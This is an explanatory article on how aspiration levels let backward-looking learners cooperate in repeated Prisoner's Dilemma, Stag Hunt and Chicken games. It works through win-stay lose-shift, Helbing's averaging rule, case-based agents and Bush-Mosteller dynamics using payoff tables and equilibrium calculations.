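# Learning to cooperate from past payoffs: aspiration levels and the shadow of the past

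## What are aspiration levels, and what cooperation problem are they meant to solve?

An aspiration level is the payoff that an agent treats as good enough. The agent repeats its last action if the payoff reached that level, and becomes more likely to try something else if it fell short. It does not search for the best action. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program, and its aspiration level may stay fixed or change with its recent payoffs. Psychologists began to study aspiration levels around 1930, and Herbert Simon based a theory of decision-making on them in the 1950s. Game theorists later applied them to the old puzzle of why two parties who could each gain by exploiting the other so often end up cooperating.

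The cooperation problem arises in social dilemmas, which *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) defines as situations where individually rational decisions can lead to socially poor outcomes. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) gives the example of two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both removed their barriers, but each is better off keeping its own whatever the other does, so the barriers stay.

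### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives

The Prisoner's Dilemma reduces such a situation to two players and two actions, cooperate and defect. Each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The running example has T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

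| Your payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 4 | P = 1 |

One way to make sense of these numbers is to imagine that each player has one point and can either keep it or spend it on a gift worth three points to the other. If both spend, each ends up with three points. If neither does, each keeps one. Hauert and Stenull (2002), in *Simple Adaptive Strategy Wins the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use this setup in their simulations, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, and note that it is equivalent to payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

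In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does. It earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Either way, the defector gains one point and the other player loses three. Since the same reasoning holds for both players, they both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Axelrod adds a second condition to the definition, that R must exceed the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other. The running game meets this condition because taking turns would earn each player an average of only 2 points a round.

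Only the relative sizes of the payoffs matter. *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns* (Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, 2005) presents one of the main models of backward-looking cooperation, using a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 100, 0, −200 and −300. Multiplying 4, 3, 1 and 0 by 100 and subtracting 300 gives these same payoffs, so the two games are equivalent. The zero in the second version is the reward for mutual cooperation, though it is easy to misread as a round in which nothing was gained. An aspiration level has to be converted in the same way, so a level of 2 in the first version becomes −100 in the second.

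Two other games share some of the difficulty. In Stag Hunt (R > T > P > S) cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, but a player who cooperates alone gets the worst payoff. In Chicken (T > R > S > P) defecting is the best reply to a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, describe Stag Hunt as involving fear without greed, Chicken as involving greed without fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma as involving both.

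The sociologists Flache and Macy (2006) illustrate all three in *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange* with a work team that can earn a bonus. The team plays Stag Hunt if the bonus depends on everyone's effort, and Chicken if the effort of some members is enough but the team loses the bonus when everyone idles. It plays a Prisoner's Dilemma if one member's effort improves the chance of a bonus too little to be worth that member's trouble, although all the members would rather work and get the bonus than idle and lose it.

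A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual cooperation is also one in Stag Hunt. The maximin is the largest payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the running game, a defector always gets at least 1 and a cooperator may get 0, so the maximin is 1, the same as P. An explanation of cooperation has to show how two players come to earn more than the maximin and keep doing so.

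### Looking ahead and looking back

In a single round, nothing leads the players to do better than mutual defection. Playing repeatedly with the same partner can make cooperation possible, but not if both players know which round is the last and reason well. Both defect in the last round because there is no later behaviour to influence. They foresee this and defect in the round before it as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument depends on a known last round, so it does not apply if the players cannot tell when their dealings will end, which Axelrod thinks is normal outside the laboratory.

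One explanation of the cooperation that can then arise is that players weigh future payoffs. In the running example, a player who defects on a cooperator gains one extra point in that round. If the partner retaliates by defecting from then on, the player gets 1 point instead of 3 in every later round. A player who gives those later rounds enough weight will therefore cooperate. The best-known retaliating rule is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

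In the other explanation, players react only to payoffs they have already received, without forming expectations about the partner or planning ahead. In the learning model that Izquierdo and colleagues study, each player uses only its own past choices and payoffs and need not even know that it has a partner. Announcing which round is last would not change its behavior. If two such players settle into cooperation, they do so because mutual cooperation has recently satisfied them both and the other combinations of choices have left at least one of them dissatisfied.

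One reason to want the second explanation, even though the first works, is that the first demands a lot of rational players. As Flache and Macy describe it, each player must expect a long-run gain and expect the partner both to retaliate against cheating and to resist the temptation to cheat. Izquierdo (2008), in *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas*, argues that classical game theory needs strong assumptions about everyone's beliefs to predict anything, and that even then it often leaves several outcomes possible and does little to explain how players would reach any of them.

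In *Social Order in Artificial Worlds*, the sociologist Michael Macy (1998) objects instead that the forward-looking account describes the wrong kind of behaviour. People stand in line, take turns and reply promptly without working out what would happen if they did not. In Macy's view, repetition matters mainly as practice, much as it does in learning to speak. This seems right for queues, but the essay relies on everyday examples and does not measure how much cooperation arises this way.

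Axelrod's theory, like the backward-looking account, does not require rational players. They may follow habits or rules of thumb, and they may even be bacteria, since natural selection can favour organisms that reciprocate if the same partners meet often enough. The two accounts differ in which payoffs they use to explain cooperation. Axelrod argues that the payoffs of later rounds make it worthwhile to cooperate now, whether a player calculates them or selection acts on them, while the backward-looking account has players change their behaviour within their own lifetimes in response to the payoffs they have just received.

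### From the law of effect to satisficing

The earliest source of the backward-looking account is the law of effect, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike drew from experiments on animals in the 1890s. In the 1911 wording that Izquierdo and colleagues quote, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response closely followed by satisfaction, and less likely to repeat one closely followed by discomfort. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. Flache and Macy point out that an action only has to come shortly before a good result, and the learner need not work out whether it caused the result. The learner can therefore come to repeat an action that preceded a good result only by coincidence, which is also how superstitions form.

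In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it matters a great deal whether a payoff of 1 satisfies a player. The law does not settle this, because 1 is better than 0 but worse than 3.

Psychologists supplied the missing standard. Kurt Lewin and his students watched people set goals for simple tasks and found that the same score could feel like success to one person and failure to another, depending on their goals. People tended to raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. In 1957 Sidney Siegel connected this idea to the theory of choice. He defined a person's aspiration level as the result that adds the most satisfaction over the next-lower result. For example, a student who cares more about moving from a C to a B than about any other step between grades has an aspiration level of B.

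Simon turned the aspiration level into a decision rule. In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it, without trying to work out the best offer that might come. Simon called this satisficing, which means keeping any action that meets the aspiration level instead of searching for the best one. Organisational researchers soon applied the idea to firms, proposing that firms keep their methods while profits reach the target and experiment when they do not. *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) brought satisficing players who learn from past rounds into the formal theory of repeated two-player games.

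A satisficing player does not look for a better payoff once its aspiration level is met. Suppose a player has an aspiration level of 2 and gets 3 a round from mutual cooperation. Defecting would bring 4, but the player is content with 3 and keeps cooperating, without conscience or fear of retaliation playing any part. A player who gets 4 by exploiting a cooperator is also content, however, and has no reason to stop, so satisficing by itself does not favour cooperation over exploitation. The exploitation ends only if the partner, who is getting 0, changes its behaviour.

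Flache and Macy coin the word "dissatisficing" for the way dissatisfied players go back to alternatives that may turn out even worse. A player stuck with a payoff of 1 in mutual defection may try cooperating, although cooperating against a defector yields 0. A player who always chose the best reply to the partner's last move would never do this.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

The simplest rule built on these ideas is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats the last action if its payoff met the aspiration level and otherwise switches to the other action. It is an extreme form of the law of effect, because a single payoff fully determines the next move, whereas Thorndike described responses that gradually grow stronger or weaker. With the aspiration level A set at 2, the rule responds to the four outcomes of the running game as follows.

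| Own move | Other's move | Payoff | Compared with A = 2 | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | Met | Cooperate |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | Missed | Defect |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | Met | Defect |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | Missed | Cooperate |

After mutual cooperation, the player gets 3, which is enough, so it cooperates again. After cooperating with a defector, it gets 0 and switches to defection. This looks like retaliation, but the player is only dropping an action that gave a low payoff. After defecting against a cooperator, it gets 4 and keeps defecting. After mutual defection, it gets 1, which is too little, so it switches to cooperation.

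A win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if their moves differed. Tit for tat prescribes the same moves in the first two rows but the opposite moves in the last two, where it returns to cooperation after exploiting a cooperator and keeps defecting after mutual defection. Tit for tat also requires observing the partner's move, whereas win-stay, lose-shift requires only the player's own last move and payoff.

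The table stays the same for any level above 1 and no higher than 3. When the level is between P and R, the rule is also called Pavlov, and Hauert and Stenull describe it as the most prominent of the strategies that use an aspiration level. They credit it to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who showed in 1993 that it can outperform tit for tat in evolving populations. At a level of 1 or below, mutual defection satisfies both players, so they keep defecting. Above 3, a player abandons even mutual cooperation. Behaviour therefore depends heavily on the level and on what, if anything, changes it.

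### The two shadows

Both explanations are now named after shadows. The better-known phrase, "the shadow of the future", goes back to Axelrod's book, which traces cooperation to the chance that the players will meet again, since the future can "cast a shadow back upon the present". Looking back on that work in *Citation Classic Commentary*, Axelrod (1992) wrote that reciprocity can emerge and remain stable if the shadow of the future is long enough.

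By 1998, Macy had contrasted the shadow of the future with "the lessons of the past". In 2005, Helbing and colleagues wrote that a "shadow of the future" may explain cooperation, but that a "shadow of the past", meaning learning from experience, can establish it too. They cited a 2002 paper by Macy and Flache on learning in social dilemmas.

Leopold-Wildburger's *The Shadow of the Past* uses the phrase "shadow of the past" differently, for an experiment in which teams played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of unknown length against a succession of partners. The teams could use their earlier games to judge how long the next one was likely to last, and they apparently came to treat an open-ended game as one with a foreseeable end. Such experience changes what players expect, so it belongs with the shadow of the future. In Helbing and colleagues' sense of the phrase, remembered payoffs affect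 the next choice directly, without a forecast.

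## How does an agent that compares remembered averages come to cooperate?

In its simplest form, win-stay, lose-shift compares only the latest payoff with a fixed aspiration level. In *Win Stay—Lose Shift*, Posch (1997) simulated players who average their payoffs over several rounds before making this comparison, and who can adjust their aspiration level as they play. Helbing and colleagues built a learner whose aspiration level is its own recent average payoff. This learner keeps or drops a response to a particular kind of round, whereas a win-stay, lose-shift player keeps or drops an action.

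### The rule

After every round, the agent is in a situation defined by its own last action and by how many players chose option 1. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where option 1 is cooperation, there are four possible situations: both cooperated, only the agent cooperated, only the partner cooperated, or both defected. For each situation, the agent has one response, which is to cooperate or defect in the next round. It revises the response to its current situation in four steps.

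1. It finds the last time it was in the same situation and averages the payoffs it has received since then, including the latest one.
2. It averages its payoffs over the last n rounds. This is its aspiration level, A, which therefore changes over time.
3. If the average from step 1 is lower than A, it reverses its response with probability q. If the average is equal or higher, it keeps the response.
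4. Whatever the comparison showed, it then reverses the response at random with a small probability e, which represents exploration.

The exploration probability depends on how well the agent has been doing:

e = max( e_min , e_max × (B − A) / (B − W) )

B and W are the best and worst payoffs per round that the players can average as a group. An agent whose recent average equals W explores with probability e_max. This probability falls linearly as the average rises, reaching e_min at B. Helbing and colleagues set n = 2, q = 1, e_max = 0.25 and e_min = 0. With these values, the agent always reverses a response that fails the comparison, and it stops exploring once its average reaches B.

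Step 1 is meant to judge a response by everything that followed it, so that one bad round does not overturn a habit that works well in the long run. But with n = 2, the comparison often has no effect. If a situation recurs in the next round, the agent has just received the same payoff twice, so the two averages are equal. If it recurs after two rounds, both averages cover the same two payoffs. A response can fail only when three or more rounds have passed.

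### Out of mutual defection

On the scale that Helbing and colleagues use, the running game has T = 100, R = 0, P = −200 and S = −300. The best group average is 0, from mutual cooperation, and the worst is −200, from mutual defection. Both agents begin by defecting, with responses that would make sense in a single round. The table gives these starting responses and the one change that each form of cooperation requires. (The last column belongs to a variant of the game with a higher T.)

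| Last round | Starting response | Change for mutual cooperation | Change for taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | | |
| Only the agent cooperated | Defect | | |
| Only the partner cooperated | Defect | | Cooperate |
| Both defected | Defect | Cooperate | |

The published formula for the two responses after defection seems to contain a misprint. It sets the probability of defecting again to 0, but the accompanying text describes continued defection as tempting, which requires a probability of 1.

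Suppose the two agents have been defecting for some time. Each has received −200 in both of the last two rounds, so its aspiration level is −200. Its average since the previous mutual defection is also −200, so the comparison gives neither agent a reason to change. Only the exploration formula still accounts for the possibility of a better payoff, and it gives e = 0.25 × (0 + 200) / (0 + 200) = 0.25. In any one round, both agents reverse their response with probability 1/16, exactly one does with probability 6/16, and neither does with probability 9/16.

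If both reverse, and each reversal takes effect at the next move, they both cooperate and get 0. Cooperation can still break down, because the average of the last two payoffs is only −100, which leaves each agent a 1 in 8 chance of reversing its response to mutual cooperation. With probability 49/64, or about 77%, neither does, and they cooperate a second time. The average then rises to 0 and exploration falls to zero. Both sides of the comparison are also 0, so the rule can no longer change what either agent does.

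The result is different when only one agent switches. If agent X starts to cooperate after mutual defection and agent Y does not, X gets −300 and Y gets 100. Their starting responses then make both defect in the next round, and each gets −200. X's average since the previous mutual defection and its average over the last two rounds are now both −250, so X keeps its new response and cooperates again. Unless a random reversal interrupts this pattern, X cooperates every second round and Y exploits it each time.

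This does not last long, since X's low average gives it a 5 in 16 chance of reversing its response each round. This exceeds the nominal maximum of 0.25 because an exploited agent does worse than the worst group average. Y, however, averages −50 and has only a 1 in 16 chance of exploring. The chance that both cooperate after a given mutual defection is about 4%, compared with 6% when both were doing equally badly. The unrewarded offers leave Y fairly well off, which makes it less likely to join in.

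The comparison matters when an attempt at cooperation goes wrong. Suppose both agents have learned to cooperate after mutual defection and have just cooperated for the first time. X then randomly reverses its response to mutual cooperation.

| Round | X | Y | Payoff to X | Payoff to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 100 | −300 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | −200 | −200 |
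| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0 | 0 |

In round 4 the agents return to a situation they last met three rounds earlier. Y has averaged −167 since then, below its average of −100 over the last two rounds, so it stops cooperating after mutual cooperation. X has averaged −33 and keeps its exploitative response. Both now defect after mutual cooperation and cooperate after mutual defection. This ends the exploitation but does not restore lasting cooperation. The pair averages −100, with each agent exploring with probability 1 in 8, until further random reversals change their responses.

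### When taking turns pays more

Axelrod's definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma rules out games in which alternating cooperation, or taking turns at exploiting each other, pays more than mutual cooperation. It does so whenever

T + S > 2R.

The running game does not meet this condition, but Helbing and colleagues also study a variant with T = 500 and the other payoffs unchanged. There, two players who take turns alternately get 500 and −300, which averages 100 each, compared with 0 from mutual cooperation.

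Stark (2010), in *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation*, observes that most research leaves such games out, and adopts an earlier proposal to call them Turn-Taking Dilemmas. They are harder than the usual game in one respect, because the players must resist temptation and also make opposite moves at the same time. The temptation remains even after they have found the pattern, since a player who has just received 500 can defect again and get −200 instead of −300.

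The exploration formula shows why the averaging rule can settle on one form of cooperation in the running game and the other in the variant. The table gives each agent's average payoff and exploration probability when the pair repeats a pattern.

| Repeated pattern | T = 100: average | T = 100: exploration | T = 500: average | T = 500: exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | −200 | 0.25 | −200 | 0.25 |
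| Both cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| They take turns | −100 | 0.125 | 100 | 0 |

Two agents who take turns in the running game keep exploring, and so do two agents who always cooperate in the variant. In each game, both agents can stop exploring only when they follow the pattern that yields the best group average.

That explains why turn-taking lasts, but the agents first have to learn to give up the better role. They cannot learn this through random exploration, because an agent that has just received 500 has a two-round average of at least 100, whatever it got the round before, and at that level exploration is zero. The change has to come from comparing remembered averages. Suppose an agent exploits its partner, spends two rounds in mutual defection and then exploits it again. Since the first exploitation it has received −200, −200 and 500, an average of 33, while its average over the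 last two rounds is 150. The response "keep defecting" was followed by the lower average, so the agent reverses it and cooperates. The partner, having just been the only cooperator, defects, and the roles swap. Once both agents have acquired this response, they can keep swapping indefinitely.

Helbing and colleagues developed the model for a game of route choice, after watching people play it in a laboratory. Two drivers choose between a freeway and a side road. If both take the freeway, each gets 0. If they split up, the one on the freeway gets 300 and the other gets −100. If both take the side road, each gets −200. The freeway is better whatever the other driver does, and no single round can give both drivers the same payoff and more than 0. To improve on that, they have to take turns on the freeway, which gives each an average of 100 per round. Stark, Helbing and colleagues (2008) stress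 in *Alternating cooperation strategies in a Route Choice Game* that this takes more than goodwill, because the drivers have to invent a pattern that extends over time and then coordinate on it.

Helbing and colleagues conjecture that the same dividing line applies to repeated two-player games in general. Stag Hunt would always lead to simultaneous cooperation, since R is the highest payoff, while Chicken could lead to either simultaneous cooperation or alternation, depending on the exact payoffs. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, has since found support for this dividing line with a different kind of model, in which individuals imitate those with higher payoffs and new strategies arise by mutation. With 1,000 individuals, a mutation rate of 1% and strategies that respond to the last two rounds, the simulated populations reached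 the maximum payoff in all 289 games tried. They cooperated fully where that gave the higher payoff and alternated where alternation did. Individuals in this model don't learn by comparing averages of their own payoffs, so the result supports the dividing line but not the learning rule.

### What happened in the simulations

As expected, the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma moved from mutual defection to simultaneous cooperation when T = 100, and came to take turns when T = 500. Helbing and colleagues illustrate each case with one run, which they describe as representative. These runs show that the rule can produce both forms of cooperation, but not how often it does so or how long it usually takes.

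There is more evidence for the route game. Over 300 rounds, average payoffs rose from about 0, the freeway equilibrium, towards 100, the average payoff from taking turns. Pairs typically swapped routes by chance several times before they kept taking turns. The curve that Helbing and colleagues fitted to their simulations implies that half of the pairs needed no more than about five such chance swaps. They had not tuned the simulation settings to match the experiment.

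No cooperation emerged without exploration (e_min and e_max both at zero). This is expected, because under mutual defection the comparison never fails, so the agents keep defecting. But exploration also has to stop, because cooperation could break down from time to time when e_min was above zero. Even a minimum of 0.01 would make one agent or the other stray from mutual cooperation about once in 50 rounds.

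Odd values of n could cause breakdowns too. In the variant with T = 500 and n = 3, an agent that takes turns and has just received 500 has a three-round average of 233, because the window covers two good rounds and one bad one. Its average since the last comparable situation is only 100, so the response that sustains the alternation fails the comparison and the agent drops it. With n = 2 the window covers one full cycle, and the problem does not arise. The choice of n therefore seems to matter more than a memory length usually does, at least for alternating cooperation. Mutual cooperation pays the same every round, so any window gives the same average.

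Before settling on this rule, Helbing and colleagues tried a standard set of equations in which strategies grow more common when they earn more than average. They applied the equations to the route game and to versions in which a strategy prescribes moves for two, three or four rounds at a time, but both drivers still ended up taking the freeway. Against a driver who alternates, staying on the freeway earns more than alternating in return, so selecting for whatever currently earns more eliminates the cooperative pattern. The averaging agents, by contrast, never work out what another response would have earned against the same partner.

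Learning from rewards in a repeated game does not in general lead to turn-taking. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had two to ten agents compete repeatedly for a single prize. The agents used Q-learning, a common method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. They took turns less well than agents acting at random on all six measures, by 34% to 74% on one of them, even though the overall division of rewards often looked fair. The game and the learners differ from those of Helbing and colleagues in too many ways to say which difference matters most.

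### How much the designer supplies

Like other backward-looking learners, an agent that follows the averaging rule needs no forecast and no beliefs about its partner. It must tell the four situations apart, and in the running game it can infer what its partner did from its own payoff because the four payoffs are all different. It must also remember its last two payoffs and, for each situation, its average payoff since that situation last arose.

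The starting responses make cooperation easier to reach. An agent begins with three of the four responses of win-stay, lose-shift with an aspiration level between P and R, and only has to learn the fourth, which is to cooperate after mutual defection. The most important of the three is to continue cooperating after mutual cooperation. With it, two agents who have just cooperated for the first time have a 49 in 64 chance of doing so again. If they had started with the opposite response, both would have to reverse it at that moment, and the chance would be 1 in 64. Cooperation would still be possible, but much harder to reach. But the starting responses are not enough on their own, because agents who follow them without exploring defect forever.

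Knowing the best and worst group averages seems to me the larger advantage for the agent. "Backward-looking" describes the aspiration level better than it describes the exploration formula.

B determines when the agents stop searching, which they could not have worked out from a history of nothing but mutual defection. If the designer set B at 100 in the running game, agents who always cooperated would still explore with probability 1 in 12, and their cooperation would keep breaking down. If B were −100, they could settle for cooperating only every second round. Assuming that agents know what the best joint pattern pays is reasonable for the laboratory game, since the experimenters had told participants that everyone could average 100 points, but much less so for agents who know only what they have earned. The simulations therefore show that agents can find the best joint pattern without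 looking ahead, provided that they know how much it pays.

### Agents that recall similar cases

A related model replaces the best and worst averages with a fixed aspiration level. In *Social dilemmas*, Izquierdo, Gotts and colleagues (2004) simulated agents that reason from cases, deciding what to do by recalling how a similar situation turned out. Two situations count as similar if each player's moves over the preceding few rounds were the same in both. An agent that has never met the situation chooses at random. If it has tried only one action there, it repeats that action if the latest payoff reached the aspiration level and otherwise tries the other. Once it has tried both, it picks the one whose most recent payoff in that situation was higher.

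In the running game with an aspiration level of 2, the outcome in a given situation depends on the two random first moves. If both agents cooperate, they are satisfied and continue. If both defect, they get 1 each, try cooperation, get 3 and stay with it. If their moves differ, the cooperator gets 0 and switches to defection, while the defector gets 4 and stays. The next time, they both get 1. The original defector then tries cooperating and gets 0. From then on both defect in that situation, because a single payoff of 0 is enough to rule out cooperation there permanently.

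Half of the possible first moves thus lead to cooperation, but the agents do not necessarily cooperate half of the time, because each pair of moves determines which situation comes next and some situations may never come up again. Izquierdo and colleagues ran most settings 10,000 times and found that aspiration levels between R and T gave substantially different cooperation rates from levels between P and R, although both lead to the same final response in every situation. The gap widened as the agents' memory grew longer.

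In Chicken, the same agents always ended up cooperating if their aspiration level was above S. They learn to avoid whichever action has given them the worst payoff, which in Chicken is defecting, because mutual defection pays least. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, cooperating alone pays least, so the agents learn to defect.

Judging an action by a single payoff is a simplification. In the software's more general design, which Gotts, Izquierdo and Polhill describe in *CASD Model 0 User Guide*, an agent can average its payoffs over several rounds after a decision and then apply the aspiration test. This makes the agent more like one that uses the averaging rule, although its aspiration level remains fixed.

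Neither kind of agent has much protection against random mistakes. Izquierdo concludes from formal work on case-based and reinforcement learners that outcomes tend to be most stable when a player who deviates alone hurts itself but not the others. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition, since a lone cooperator loses and its partner gains. Mutual cooperation doesn't meet it because a lone defector gains at its partner's expense, which gives the partner a reason to change its behaviour too.

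## Why can dissatisfaction lead two players out of mutual defection?

Players whose aspiration level stays above the payoff from mutual defection are dissatisfied with it, so they can leave it without random exploration. In the running game, mutual defection pays only 1, so two players with an aspiration level of 2 become more likely to cooperate, which gets them away from constant defection. The averaging agents of Helbing and colleagues leave mutual defection only through random exploration, because their aspiration level sinks to whatever mutual defection pays. Lasting cooperation also takes some luck, and how much depends on the aspiration level and on how fast the players learn.

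### The Bush-Mosteller rule

The psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller published the standard model of this kind of learning in 1955. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1965, and Macy built on their work in 1991 to show how players who merely seek rewards and avoid punishments can escape mutual defection. In 2002, Macy and Flache compared the model's effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

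A Bush-Mosteller player cooperates with some probability p and otherwise defects. After each round, it turns its payoff into a stimulus, s, which measures how satisfying the payoff was:

s = (payoff − A) / (largest possible distance between a payoff and A)

The stimulus lies between −1 and 1. The player then changes the probability, q, of the action it has just taken:

- if s is zero or positive, new q = q + l × s × (1 − q)
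- if s is negative, new q = q + l × s × q

The learning rate, l, is a number between 0 and 1. A satisfactory payoff raises q by a fraction of the difference between q and 1, and an unsatisfactory payoff lowers q by a fraction of its current value. The probability of the other action is always 1 − q.

To use the first formula, the player must know the largest possible distance, as Izquierdo notes. This information helps the player less than the best group average, which the designer supplies in the averaging rule, because it affects only the size of the steps and not when the player stops searching.

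Flache and Macy set A at 2 in their simulations because this is the average of the four payoffs, which a player would expect if both players chose at random. The largest distance between a payoff and A is then also 2. The table shows the stimuli and their effect on p, with an example for a player who starts at p = 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.5.

| Own move | Other's move | Payoff | Stimulus | Change in p | Example: new p |
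|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0.5 | up by (l/2)(1 − p) | 0.625 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −1 | down by lp | 0.25 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 1 | down by lp | 0.25 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | −0.5 | up by (l/2)(1 − p) | 0.625 |

Matching moves make a player more likely to cooperate, and differing moves less likely. This is a gradual form of win-stay, lose-shift. Even when l is close to 1, the two rules differ, because payoffs of 3 and 1 raise p only about halfway to certainty.

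If both players start with the same p, each outcome also changes it by the same amount for both. When one exploits the other, p falls by lp for both players, because the exploiter got a high payoff from defecting and the victim got a low payoff from cooperating. Their values of p therefore stay equal, and a single number describes the pair.

### Where the pushes cancel out

When both players cooperate with probability p, their moves match with probability p² + (1 − p)² and differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Multiplying each probability by the change it brings gives the expected change in p over one round:

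l × [ (p² + (1 − p)²) × (1 − p)/2 − 2p(1 − p) × p ] = (l/2) × (1 − p) × (1 − 2p − 2p²)

This is zero when p = 1 and when 2p² + 2p = 1. The only positive solution of the second equation is

p = (√3 − 1)/2 = 1/(1 + √3) ≈ 0.37

The learning rate cancels out, so fast and slow learners have the same balancing point, 0.37. Below it, p tends to rise, and above it, p tends to fall unless it is exactly 1. Two players who always defect therefore go from p = 0 to p = l/2 after one round.

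Flache and Macy call the balancing point a self-correcting equilibrium, which they define as a point where the expected change is zero even though the players can still receive satisfactory or unsatisfactory payoffs. Izquierdo and colleagues also require that a pair tends to return to the point after a small disturbance. They found a Stag Hunt in which cooperating half the time meets the original definition, but some small departures from that point grow. The balancing point in the running example meets both definitions.

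At this point the players have not settled on one outcome. Both defect in about 40% of rounds, both cooperate in 13%, and one exploits the other in 46%. Each earns √3 (about 1.73) points a round, well above the maximin of 1 but below the aspiration level. Each is dissatisfied whenever the other defects, which happens in 63% of rounds.

The other solution, p = 1, is a self-reinforcing equilibrium. Both players are certain to cooperate, both get 3, and neither has a reason to change. But the expected change is negative everywhere between 0.37 and 1, so a pair that always moved by the expected amount would never reach p = 1.

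### Escape by a lucky run

In any one round, p goes either up or down rather than moving by the average amount, and several matches in a row can raise it a long way. With a learning rate of 0.5, each match closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 1. Starting from 0.37, six consecutive matches take p to 0.52, 0.64, 0.73, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.89. The chance of six in a row is only about 4.5%, but the players get repeated chances as they keep playing.

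Flache and Macy call this kind of escape stochastic collusion. The players don't intend to collude, and they don't cooperate much early in the run. At p = 0.37, a match is three times as likely to be mutual defection as mutual cooperation. Mutual defection helps because it disappoints both players at once. As p rises, most matches become mutual cooperation, and further matches become more likely.

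A long run can still fail near the end. At p = 0.95, the next moves match about 90% of the time, and p then rises to 0.96. Otherwise, one player defects and p drops to 0.475 for both. The most likely change is therefore a small rise, but the average change is a fall of about 0.03. Most attempts fail because p falls on average, but one can eventually succeed because a small rise is the most likely change.

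Successful runs are not especially rare among fast learners. If two players each cooperate with probability 0.9 and have a learning rate of 0.5, Izquierdo and colleagues put the chance that both cooperate in every round from then on at about 44%. With a learning rate of 1/16, the chance is about 1 in 700. Slow learners need many more successes to become nearly certain of cooperating, and either player may defect in the meantime.

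### Which aspiration levels work

In the running game, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players as long as A is above 1 and below 3. These limits are the maximin and the reward for mutual cooperation. Anywhere between them, repeating the calculation above gives the balancing point

p = 1 / (1 + √((A + 1)/(A − 1)))

The table compares a level near each end with the middle one.

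| Aspiration level | Stimulus after mutual cooperation | Stimulus after mutual defection | Balancing p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.64 | −0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2.8 | 0.07 | −0.64 | 0.41 |

At an aspiration level of 1.2, the players find mutual cooperation very rewarding, but mutual defection hardly disappoints them, so they make few attempts to leave it. At 2.8, they try to leave more often, but mutual cooperation is barely good enough and takes a long time to become a habit. Flache and Macy likewise write that reciprocity depends on a balance between the punishment for defection and the reward for cooperation.

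When the aspiration level is above 3, even mutual cooperation disappoints both players. Each is satisfied only by exploiting the other, which both cannot do at once, so they never settle. With an aspiration level of 3.5, the balancing point is about 0.43. These players can therefore cooperate more often for a while than players with a level of 2 who have not yet escaped, but their cooperation never lasts.

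If the aspiration level is between 0 and 1, mutual defection satisfies both players too, so they may settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on where they start and on chance. Below 0, every payoff is satisfactory, and even a player who is constantly exploited can get used to cooperating. In Chicken with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, exploitation can become permanent at any level below 1, because the lone cooperator gets 1 instead of 0.

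The rule doesn't explain why a player's aspiration level should lie in the right range or stay there. When Flache and Macy let the level drift towards recent payoffs, cooperation arose but soon broke down.

### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is the hardest case

Flache and Macy simulated each of the three games 1,000 times with a high learning rate and an aspiration level of 2, and measured how often mutual cooperation stabilised within 250 rounds. It stabilised most often in Stag Hunt, less often in Chicken and least often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The games used the same four payoffs in different orders. The balancing points and stimuli derived from the formulas help explain the ranking.

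| Game | T, R, P, S | Balancing p | Stimulus after mutual cooperation | Stimulus after mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.37 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chicken | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 4, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

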